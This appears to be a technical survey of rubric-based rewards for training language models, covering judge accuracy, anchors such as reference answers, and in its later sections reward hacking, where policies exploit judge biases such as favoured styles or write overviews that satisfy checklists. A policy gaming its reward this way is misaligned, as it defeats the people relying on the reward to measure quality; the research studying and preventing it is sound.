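The two conventions usually train the policy in the same way. Giving an answer 0.9 for avoiding a mistake, instead of subtracting 0.9 for making it, raises every answer's score by 0.9, and GRPO removes that constant when it subtracts the group's average. The conventions can train the policy differently when scores are clipped. If the penalties outweigh the credits in every answer, all the answers score 0 and the policy gets no signal about which was least bad.

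A pitfall's wording has to match the sign of its weight, and it is easy to get this wrong. In the bicarbonate rubric as the model wrote it, the pitfall reads "Does not mention the risks" and carries −1, so an answer loses a point for the omission. In the chemistry rubric, the pitfall reads "must not incorrectly assume" and also carries −1. Read literally, this criterion deducts a point from answers that avoid the error. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively in training, which would remove the problem if the rewording was reliable.

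HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, uses negative points. Its conversations came from synthetic generation and from people trying to provoke failures, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, reports that 39% of the criteria measure completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% communication and 4% following instructions.

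Inspect Evals illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants to start her on insulin. An answer earns 5 points for explaining why insulin is needed, 7 for instructions on monitoring safety, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about the dose, for a maximum of 22. It loses 8 points for made-up clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation. An answer that meets all four positive criteria but invents clinical facts gets 14 out of 22, or 0.64.

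Physicians who answered the HealthBench conversations without AI help scored 0.13. Those who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49). So physicians can write criteria that their own unaided answers mostly fail to meet, probably in part because doctors answer briefly and many of the criteria concern completeness. This is encouraging for training, since a rubric doesn't limit the policy to the quality of its author's own answers. It also means a high score is weak evidence that a model gives better advice than a doctor.

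### One score for the whole rubric

In *implicit aggregation*, the judge sees all the criteria at once, with their categories, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. The judge decides how much each criterion counts, so no one has to choose numerical weights. It may treat failing an essential criterion as disqualifying, although Gunjal and colleagues only instructed it to consider the criteria "holistically".

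With 7.5 criteria and 16 answers per prompt, giving each answer a single rating also takes only 16 calls to the judge, while separate verdicts on each criterion take about 120. But a single rating doesn't show which criteria produced the score, or whether the judge applied them all. Rao and Callison-Burch use a separate call for each criterion because a judge's opinion on one point can otherwise influence its verdict on the next.

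Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results from implicit aggregation and describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. A weighted sum lets a response offset a serious failure by meeting less important criteria. The judge may sometimes score such a response lower, which would explain the result, but they did not test this.

### Rubrics against reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the two kinds of rubric reward with three alternatives: a direct 1-to-10 rating with no anchor, a 1-to-10 rating based on comparison with the reference answer, and a fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing no errors. They report that the best rubric reward improved on the direct rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard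 multiple-choice science questions. The advantage over the reference-based rating was small. The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because, they argue, it missed what each prompt requires.

A second experiment on HealthBench separated the effect of the reference from that of the rubric. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 of its prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

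| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating, no anchor | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without references | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics a model wrote from references | 35.9% |

Using either a reference answer or a rubric written without one added about 8 points over direct rating. Turning the reference into a rubric added another 4. Imitating the expert answers did worst, so they were more useful for grading than for copying.

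Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric reward "significantly" beats the reference-based one, but the difference is 0.3 points. When Inspect Evals ran models on 250 HealthBench conversations, the standard errors were about 2 points, which suggests roughly 1 point for 1,000 conversations. By that rough measure, the 4-point gain from turning references into rubrics is probably real, but the gap between physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is too small to interpret.

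The researchers also varied the design of the rubric, again with criteria that o3-mini wrote from references. The essential criteria alone gave a score of 34.9%, and the full rubric gave 37.2%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%, and removing the category labels raised it slightly, to 38.8%. More criteria seem to help, but marking their importance doesn't seem to. The second result may be partly due to the test, because HealthBench also adds up points, so a policy that sacrifices one vital item for others loses only that item's points in the final evaluation too.

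When models wrote rubrics without references, GPT-4o's rubrics produced the best policy, which scored 34.2%. Policies trained with rubrics from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%, a narrow range given how much the models differ in size.

To find out which judges benefit most from rubrics, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with four different judges, on medical prompts with model-written rubrics:

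| Judge used in training | Direct rating | With rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |
| Qwen 32B | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 22.0% | 26.7% |

The smallest judge gained the most, 4.7 points, and with a rubric it trained a better policy than the larger Qwen judges did. Gains did not fall steadily as judges got larger, since the 14B judge gained almost nothing and GPT-4o-mini gained 2.6 points. A separate test without training gave similar results. The researchers took 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved, had a model make a worse version of each, and checked whether the judge scored the original higher. Rubrics improved accuracy for every judge, especially the small ones, and rubrics written from reference answers worked better than those written without them.

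The HealthBench results share a weakness because the final test resembled the training. HealthBench is a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini judged both the main training runs and the tests. A policy that learned which phrasings lead GPT-4o-mini to mark a criterion as met would score higher on both. Rao and Callison-Burch had a second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, grade fresh answers from their policy before and after training. The gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance with 81 prompts.

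Two results suggest that practice on the test's own kind of criteria doesn't explain all of the improvement. Rubric training also modestly improved scores on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers and no rubrics. And physicians' rubrics did no better than those a model wrote from references. If such practice were the main benefit, the physicians' rubrics should have had a clear advantage, because physicians also wrote the test's criteria.

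### Checklists for instructions

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, applied a similar idea to everyday instructions, where no reference answer exists. They had Qwen2.5-72B write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. To get useful questions, they first sampled answers of varying quality from smaller models and had Qwen list the ways an answer could fail. Qwen also rated each question's importance from 0 to 100.

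The same model then judged each answer, scoring it from 0 to 100 on every question. The researchers averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Language models are bad at some simple checks, such as counting letters, so where possible the researchers also had the model write a short program and averaged the program's result with the judge's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted average across all questions as the better of the two. The 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question became training data for DPO. The researchers used the checklist here to choose between answers, instead of to supply a reward during training as in GRPO.

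In one example, the instruction was to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a string of gibberish in several languages. With a checklist that covered whether the text was Spanish and whether the translation was accurate, the same judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the gibberish 0.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Skywork was one of the strongest available reward models. The first three benchmarks measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general helpfulness:

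| Training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative. A judge ten times the size of the policy made the policy slightly worse on all five benchmarks without a checklist, and better on all five with one. But the paper's title is too strong. The reward model was slightly ahead of checklists on Arena-Hard and far ahead on AlpacaEval, and it predicted human preferences between answers more accurately. Checklists were the better training signal where the instruction spelled out what the answer had to contain.

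Viswanathan and colleagues also found that, in early experiments, policies sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied the checklists. They then added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the response address the request directly and suit its context.

### When the reference does better

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, compared four rewards on the same data. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn web documents into about 100,000 questions in ten fields, each with a reference answer and a rubric of about 11 criteria, a quarter of them negative. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base and the judge was Qwen3-32B. These are the scores on three of their seven benchmarks and the average of all seven:

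| Reward | HealthBench | WritingBench | IFEval | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge without an anchor | 44.4 | 38.8 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Generic rubric | 46.0 | 39.2 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Similarity to the reference | 50.1 | 37.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Prompt-specific rubric | 41.5 | 38.2 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

The reference-based reward is the best of the four on HealthBench and by far the worst on IFEval, which tests instructions such as length limits and required keywords. Li and colleagues explain that good medical answers share much of their content with a strong reference, while similarity to a reference doesn't capture whether a response obeys IFEval's explicit constraints. That accounts for a lack of improvement, but the IFEval score of 10.5, compared with 34.2 for the judge without any anchor, suggests that training made the policy worse. Perhaps the policy learned to imitate the style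 of the references regardless of the instructions. Li and colleagues scored similarity alone, so a looser comparison might have worked better.

Prompt-specific rubrics have the highest average, but almost all of their lead comes from IFEval. Without that benchmark, the four rewards average between 52.1 and 52.8, with the generic rubric slightly ahead. On HealthBench, the prompt-specific rubrics did worse than even the judge without an anchor, by more than the statistical error, although they had done best in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

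Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Gunjal and colleagues trained on medical prompts, while only about 14% of the ARES questions concern medicine. The ARES criteria come from individual web documents, so they may reward particular facts more than the thoroughness and caution that HealthBench measures. Li and colleagues also computed rewards by adding up separate verdicts, while Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by letting the judge weigh the whole rubric at once.

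## How much judging ability an anchor can replace

In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter judge with rubrics trained a better policy than two larger judges did. This result fits the *weak-judge argument* that a judge can be weaker than the policy it trains, because the anchor supplies the knowledge the judge lacks and applying a stated criterion takes less ability than doing the task. If the argument is right, a policy could overtake its judge and keep improving for as long as someone can supply good anchors.

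Researchers can test the argument before any training by having judges of different ability grade the same fixed answers, with and without an anchor. These tests favour the weak judge because no policy has yet learned to exploit its mistakes.

### Exam answers and an official key

The best evidence for the argument is Jhen-Ke Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026). Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations, in eight subjects including mathematics, geography and Chinese. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the published exam files and extracted a scoring standard for each question. Each standard contained the official answer, if there was one, and any criteria and point levels the examining board had published.

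Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, then answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which produced six answer sheets. Lin added a sheet of official answers and a blank one. The same six configurations graded all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 grades.

More reasoning raised Luna's exam score from 0.790 to 0.934 of full marks, but it changed the average mark that Luna or Sonnet gave as a judge by at most 0.006. Differences between the answers explain 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between the judges explain 0.2%. The rest comes from particular judges being harsh or lenient on particular answers. Two frontier models gave nearly the same marks as the cheap judges.

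To find out which part of the scoring standard mattered, Lin removed pieces of it for twelve questions and had the six judges grade again. The measure of agreement is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC. If $\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}$ is the variance between answers, $\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}$ the variance in strictness between judges and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ the remaining variance, then

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

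An ICC of 1 means every judge gives an answer the same mark, so any of them can do the grading, while at 0 the marks carry no information about the answers.

| What the judge saw besides the question and the answer | ICC |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect. Removing the official answer as well lowered agreement, raised the average mark by 0.074 and made the judges' reasoning effort matter again. On one mathematics question and one civics question, the judges still separated good answers from bad ones as well as before, apparently because they could work out the answer themselves. But on questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the writers' scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. We should expect this if the official answer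 supplies knowledge that the judge lacks.

An ICC can also fall because the answers differ less, even if judges disagree no more than usual. Suppose judges' marks for the same answer vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the answers themselves differ with a standard deviation of 0.22, the ICC is about 0.95. If they differ by only 0.043, it drops to about 0.43. Lin's study had six other questions, for which the boards had published no criteria. Their ICC was 0.466, mostly because all the answers got similar marks. The same can happen in training when a policy's answers to a prompt become more alike.

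High agreement also doesn't show that the marks are right, and Lin, working alone, had no human graders to compare them with. The judges did give official answers nearly full marks and empty sheets zero, but most answers that a policy writes are somewhere in between. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a Polish study that compared a model's marks with those of the examining committee for a public-procurement appeals board. Given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, the model gave three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. On RiceChem, a set of chemistry exam answers, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language models judged between 76% and 79% of the criteria correctly.

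Lin's cheap judges were also not very weak, and Lin says the study leaves open how far down the capability scale the result holds. The six main judges were the same models as the writers, so none graded a writer far above its own level. A frontier model had already turned the exam files into scoring standards.

### A small judge with the key

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) tested smaller judges on answers whose correctness could be computed. The 755 questions concern perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way, and a program calculated the correct answer to each from 45,441 device records. Six versions of a system built on Qwen3-14B wrote 4,530 answers of a few sentences each. One version answered from memory, and the other five looked up papers or database records first.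 Only 20.4% of the answers were correct.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B. Han and colleagues showed them the question and answer alone, then added the material the system had retrieved, or instead added the correct result with a rule for how close an answer had to be. These are the judges' kappas against the true verdicts:

| Judge | Question and answer only | With retrieved material | With the correct result |
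|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.557 | 0.576 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.087 | 0.226 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.112 | 0.248 | 0.621 |

Both small models judged better when given the correct result than a frontier model did without it. Qwen3-8B did so even when grading a larger model's answers, which is the situation the weak-judge argument describes. Without the result, Qwen3-14B rated the version that answered from memory as the best of the six, although it was the worst, with 4.2% of its answers correct.

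But the last column is also evidence against the argument. The small models were far less reliable than Opus, even though all three judges had the same key and had to do little more than compare a claim with a number. Qwen3-8B accepted 17.0% of the wrong answers, while Opus accepted 0.1%. Wrong answers were so common that they made up about two fifths of everything Qwen3-8B accepted. Han and colleagues ran the small models in a compressed form, which may explain some of the gap, but a developer who trains with a cheap judge is likely to do the same.

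The middle column shows that the form of the knowledge matters too. Eight passages from the literature can't establish a median over hundreds of devices, so the retrieved material hardly helped Opus. For the version that queried a database, the judge also saw the queries and their results, which helped it notice some mistakes, such as a mean where the question asked for a median. It still accepted 26.0% of that version's wrong answers, compared with 46.6% without the retrieved material and 0.8% with the correct result. When an anchor contains only the evidence, the judge has to derive the answer itself, which a weak judge may not be able to do.

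### Who sets the strictness

If applying a criterion takes little ability, different judges should reach similar verdicts from the same criteria. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested this with reports on the security of invented cloud-computing systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses themselves, so they knew that 24 reports were correct and that 48 had one flaw each. The judge saw the report, a checklist and a full inventory of the system. A report passed only if it met every check.

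The pass rate for correct reports depended much more on the checks than on which model was the judge. Three Claude models of different sizes passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports when they used six checks per system that a researcher wrote by hand. They passed between 0% and 4.2% when they used twelve checks that Claude Opus wrote. Sonnet rejected every flawed report with either list. Most of the model-written checks that failed a correct report required something that wasn't part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

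The judges differed much more when the standard left the decision to them. In one test, they rated reports from 1 to 5 for groundedness, completeness and usefulness, and a report passed only if it scored 5 on all three. Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. With no criteria, every judge passed every correct report, but also passed between 75% and 100% of the reports that had missed a planted weakness.

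The pattern also appeared in 80 answers and summaries that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. Sonnet passed 80.6% of these when it gave a free verdict and 41.2% when it applied ten general checks. One check forbade any conclusion beyond what the source directly supports. It failed more than half of the faithful answers, because answering a question from several passages usually takes some inference.

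These results support the view that judges don't need much ability to apply a concrete criterion. But the test was easy, because every judge came from the same company and was given all the relevant facts. The experiment also shows that a capable judge doesn't make up for a bad checklist. If the model-written checks were used as an all-or-nothing reward, nearly every answer would fail and the policy would learn nothing. If the checks were combined in a weighted sum, the policy would earn points for adding unwanted advice, whichever Claude model did the judging.

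### Checking one criterion in a long output

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on outputs much longer than exam answers or security findings. The researchers collected 2,458 cases, each consisting of an output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output met it. About two thirds of the cases were research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens. The rest were records of a coding assistant at work, including its messages, tool use and failed attempts, which averaged 49,400 tokens. Two groups of annotators labelled every case independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the remaining cases by going back to the evidence.

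Peng and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of two rates, the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. Guessing scores 50. These are the results for six of the 18 judges, with the annotators' own scores against the final labels:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
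| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

Qwen3.5 9B does well for a weak judge on research reports, coming within 7 points of the best judge even though some of the reports came from Gemini 3 Pro, a far stronger model. On coding records it trails the best judge by 18 points. The criteria there are just as explicit, but the judge may have to check every tool use in a very long record to decide whether the assistant followed a rule. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, is close to guessing on the research reports, so stated criteria don't help judges below some level of ability.

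The researchers read through the frontier models' mistakes and found two main kinds. In *partial satisfaction*, the judge accepts an output that meets only part of the criterion. In *requirement expansion*, it adds a requirement that isn't in the criterion, such as particular wording. In one case of partial satisfaction, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or to mention this rule. A user asked for a key, and the assistant refused but cited the rule. The criterion was whether it had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret, which was a different requirement.

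Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, which suggests that a vote among several judges could correct individual judges' errors. On other tasks, however, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found different kinds of judge to be "wrong in the same places", so a vote would not help much there. Repeated votes from one judge improved accuracy for the first three to five votes, but the remaining errors were ones the judge made consistently.

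Long outputs also make it harder to save money by judging several criteria in one call. Putting four or five criteria into one call lowered the accuracy of every judge Peng and colleagues tested on coding records, often by more than 10 points. On RiceChem's short chemistry answers, judging the whole rubric in one call changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points.

### Criteria that contain their own answer

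Before the test, Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify. One removed criterion required an output to use the most up-to-date information but did not specify a date. A judge can apply such a criterion only if it already knows what the latest information is. The weak-judge argument does not hold for criteria like this, which many rubrics contain.

A *self-contained* criterion states everything the judge needs to know. A *knowledge-demanding* criterion makes the judge rely on what it knows already. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, instruct their rubric writers to avoid the second kind, and the Canadian and Nobel examples below are theirs:

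| Self-contained | Knowledge-demanding |
|---|---|
| States that the dose is 5 mg | States the correct dose |
| Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa | Mentions the capital of Canada |
| Names Pierre Agostini, Ferenc Krausz or Anne L'Huillier | Names a winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics |
| Warns that Buspar with Zoloft may cause serotonin syndrome | Is factually correct about drug interactions |

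Suppose the policy recommends 50 mg. To apply the first criterion on the left, a judge has to find the dose in the answer and see that 50 is not 5. This takes some skill, because an answer that recommends half a 10 mg tablet meets the criterion without containing the number 5, but the judge doesn't need to know any pharmacology. To apply the criterion on the right, the judge has to know the correct dose, which is most of what it would need to answer the question itself.

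Checking whether an answer is factually correct can take more knowledge than writing it. The policy can include only facts it gets right, but the judge has to be able to check any fact the policy includes. So the claim that applying a criterion takes less ability than doing the task is plausible for self-contained criteria but false for many that require outside knowledge.

Both kinds are in use. The experts who wrote the criteria for *ProfBench* (2025), a test of professional knowledge, were told to make each one usable on its own, and the judge doesn't see the original task. By contrast, under one prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge has to decide whether a claim is "factually correct according to your knowledge". A single rubric can also contain both kinds. The bicarbonate rubric that Gunjal and colleagues generated states the first dose but also has a criterion about using the patient's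 weight and blood values correctly, which a judge can check only by following the calculation.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) studies how well judges assess the values, such as a date or a city, that an AI agent fills in when it calls a tool such as a flight search. The judges, which ranged up to 27 billion parameters, were less likely to accept a correct value if it did not appear in the material they saw. When they were shown an expected value that a model had worked out beforehand from the full history, all six became better at separating right values from wrong ones. In one test, values worked out by Qwen3-8B improved the verdicts of a 27B judge, so an anchor doesn't have to come from a model stronger than the judge. However, a judge that sees one correct value may reject another that is equally correct.

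Abdoli and colleagues had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics on culture and language, then compared five frontier judges' grades with the speakers' own. Although the speakers were instructed otherwise, some criteria relied on a native speaker's sense of what a phrase or custom implies, and these criteria were the main source of error for all five judges. Only one person graded each answer, so some of the disagreement may come from the human grades.

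The results of Peng and colleagues fit the same pattern. On research reports, Qwen3.5 9B scored 3.2 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on criteria about numbers, 3.9 below on format, 7.5 below on facts and 11.8 below on logic. A judge's ability mattered most where it had to follow an argument, even after the researchers had removed the criteria that depended on missing information.

A rubric author who knows the correct dose can rewrite "states the correct dose" as a self-contained criterion in a few seconds. Rewriting "contains no false claims" the same way would require listing every false claim a policy might make. The author also can't spell out what sound reasoning would look like in an answer that takes an unexpected route. Self-contained criteria therefore require less ability from the judge and more from the author, who also has to anticipate what the policy will write.

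### Why criteria helped in training but not in the exam

Lin found no benefit from adding criteria to an official answer. Yet Gunjal and colleagues got a policy that scored about 4 points higher on HealthBench by turning reference answers into criteria. The results probably differ mainly because of the kind of question. The official answer to a geography or chemistry question usually fixes what a correct answer must say, and the criteria mostly divide the points among its parts. A doctor's answer to a patient is one of many good answers, and it doesn't show which of its parts are essential.

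*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) similarly concludes from an experiment with summaries that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer but does harm when it is one of many. Judges given both the article and a human-written summary wrongly flagged 70% of sound summaries, 39 percentage points more than judges given the article alone. On Shi and colleagues' open-ended tasks, a reference raised the average agreement between two judges only from 76.6% to 81.4%.

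Lin's experiment couldn't show whether criteria help with open-ended writing. Three of the twelve questions were essays without an official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with nothing to score against. But the six writers' essays always scored within 0.04 of one another, whether or not the judges had criteria. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may not have been able to tell them apart. Either way, the finding that criteria are redundant is based on the nine questions that had an official answer.

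The two studies also used different judges. Sonnet 5 can work out from an official answer which points deserve credit, but GPT-4o-mini, the older and weaker model that Gunjal and colleagues used, may need those points listed. Lin also measured whether judges agree, while Gunjal and colleagues measured how well the trained policy did on HealthBench, which is itself built on rubrics.

Legal exams are a useful middle case because they have a sample solution but also accept other well-argued answers. Nagl reports a study of German law exams in which GPT-5 agreed with human graders more closely when it had the grading scheme than when it had the sample solution, and most closely with both. Criteria can therefore help even a strong judge that already has a reference answer. The same additions lowered agreement for GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.1, so a developer can't assume an anchor that helps one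 judge will help the next.

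## What training does with a judge's mistakes

The judges in the last section graded fixed answers. During training, the policy's answers change in response to the judge's verdicts, so an error that is rare at first can become common if it earns reward. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a source of reward.

### One criterion, scored with errors

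Take a single criterion, and let $p$ be the chance that the policy's answer truly meets it. The judge makes two kinds of application error. With probability $f$, the false-positive rate, it marks an unmet criterion as met. With probability $n$, the false-negative rate, it marks a met criterion as unmet. An answer can earn the credit honestly, with probability $p(1-n)$, or by mistake, with probability $(1-p)f$. The expected score is the sum:

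$$p(1-n) + (1-p)f = f + p(1 - f - n).$$

Suppose $f$ is 0.2 and $n$ is 0.05 for every answer. A policy that meets the criterion 30% of the time has an expected score of 0.425, and one that meets it 60% of the time has an expected score of 0.65. Each point of real improvement adds 0.75 points to the expected score. The $f$ at the front cancels out under GRPO because it is the same for all answers, so the policy can raise its expected score only by raising $p$. The errors weaken the signal and add noise, but they reverse its direction only if $f + n$ is greater than 1.

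Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors, mostly on mathematics, and find that policies can tolerate many random ones. In one study, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. However, a Llama policy in the same study collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

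The danger comes when $f$ depends on how the answer is written. Suppose the judge is easily impressed by one style, so that $f$ is 0.6 for answers in that style and 0.2 for plain ones, while $n$ stays at 0.05:

| Answer | $p$ | $f$ | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.425 |
| Plain, after real improvement | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| Impressive style, no improvement | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.705 |
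| Impressive style, worse content | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 |

Changing the style increases the reward more than doubling the chance of meeting the criterion does, even if the new style makes the content worse. It also weakens the incentive to improve afterwards, because each point of real improvement adds only 0.35 points of reward instead of 0.75.

A test on fixed answers can easily miss this. If 2% of the test answers that don't meet the criterion are in the impressive style, the average false-positive rate is 0.208, almost the same as for plain answers. Training can then lead the policy to write almost nothing but such answers. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs at first than on whether the policy can learn to trigger it.

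A judge's error rates can also change because the answers improve. Gupta and Joshi report a test in which a judge without reference answers correctly rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. In the formula, $f$ was 0.32 for the weak model and 0.83 for the strong one. The test involved no training, but $f$ would rise in the same way as a policy improves during training, because a capable model's wrong answers are harder to recognise.

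### Which mistakes a policy exploits

GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already writes sometimes. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*. If the judge accepts one kind 90% of the time but the policy writes it once in 1,000 answers, its exposure is 0.0009. A kind that the judge accepts only 30% of the time, but that the policy writes once in 100 answers, has an exposure of 0.003 and earns more than three times as many undeserved rewards.

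Lyu and colleagues tested this by mixing 14 kinds of bad answer into a small policy's fine-tuning data in different amounts, then training the policy on maths problems against seven judges. The policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of bad answer it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, but that was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only six of them.

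Judges' accuracy on fixed answers was a misleading guide to whether the policy would exploit them in training. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, and a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one. The judge with higher overall accuracy accepted some kinds of bad answer much more often than the other did. Both judges were given the correct result, so a complete anchor did not prevent the exploitation.

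All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that the policy rarely solved. GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains why. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6. If it accepts six, each gets about +0.6. A wrongly accepted answer therefore has the most influence where good answers are scarce, which is also where the policy has the most to learn.

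When the researchers left the bad answers out of the policy's fine-tuning data, the policy exploited no flaws within 300 steps. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of which flaw a policy exploits first than of how often policies exploit any flaw.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same process with rubrics. They describe the judge's score as a sum of three parts:

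$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}.$$

In ordinary training, nobody can observe these parts separately. Wang and colleagues built a test environment, CHERRL, in which the bias is known because the researchers add it themselves. One judge grades the answer normally, and a second adds 0.5 to the reward whenever the answer has a chosen stylistic feature. The bonus is large, since an answer counts as successful if its normal score exceeds 0.5.

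Researchers trained a Qwen policy with 4 billion parameters on instruction following and on HealthBench, with four different features for each. In six of the eight runs, the policy adopted the feature while its normal score stalled or fell. This began between step 68 and step 478, depending on the run. The policy adopted features by step 116 if they had been about as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, but only at step 301 or later if they had been rarer in successful answers. It seems to adopt a feature sooner when the feature often appears in good answers, because training then rewards both together. With only six runs, this is suggestive at most.

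The untrained policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training with the normal judge raised this to 47.4, while the three exploited runs ended at 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. So exploitation didn't always cancel what the policy had learned, but one run ended well below where it started.

### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues studied ordinary rubric training, with no added bias. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, they trained once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A *reference panel* of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the policy's answers but played no part in its training. The panel and the training judge used the same rubrics and the same formula for adding up verdicts, so any gap between their scores comes from how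 they applied the criteria.

The researchers chose the two judges by comparing candidates with the panel's majority vote on answers from the untrained policy. The figures are percentages of all verdicts:

| Judge | Domain | Agrees with panel | Wrongly marked met | Wrongly marked unmet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
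| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

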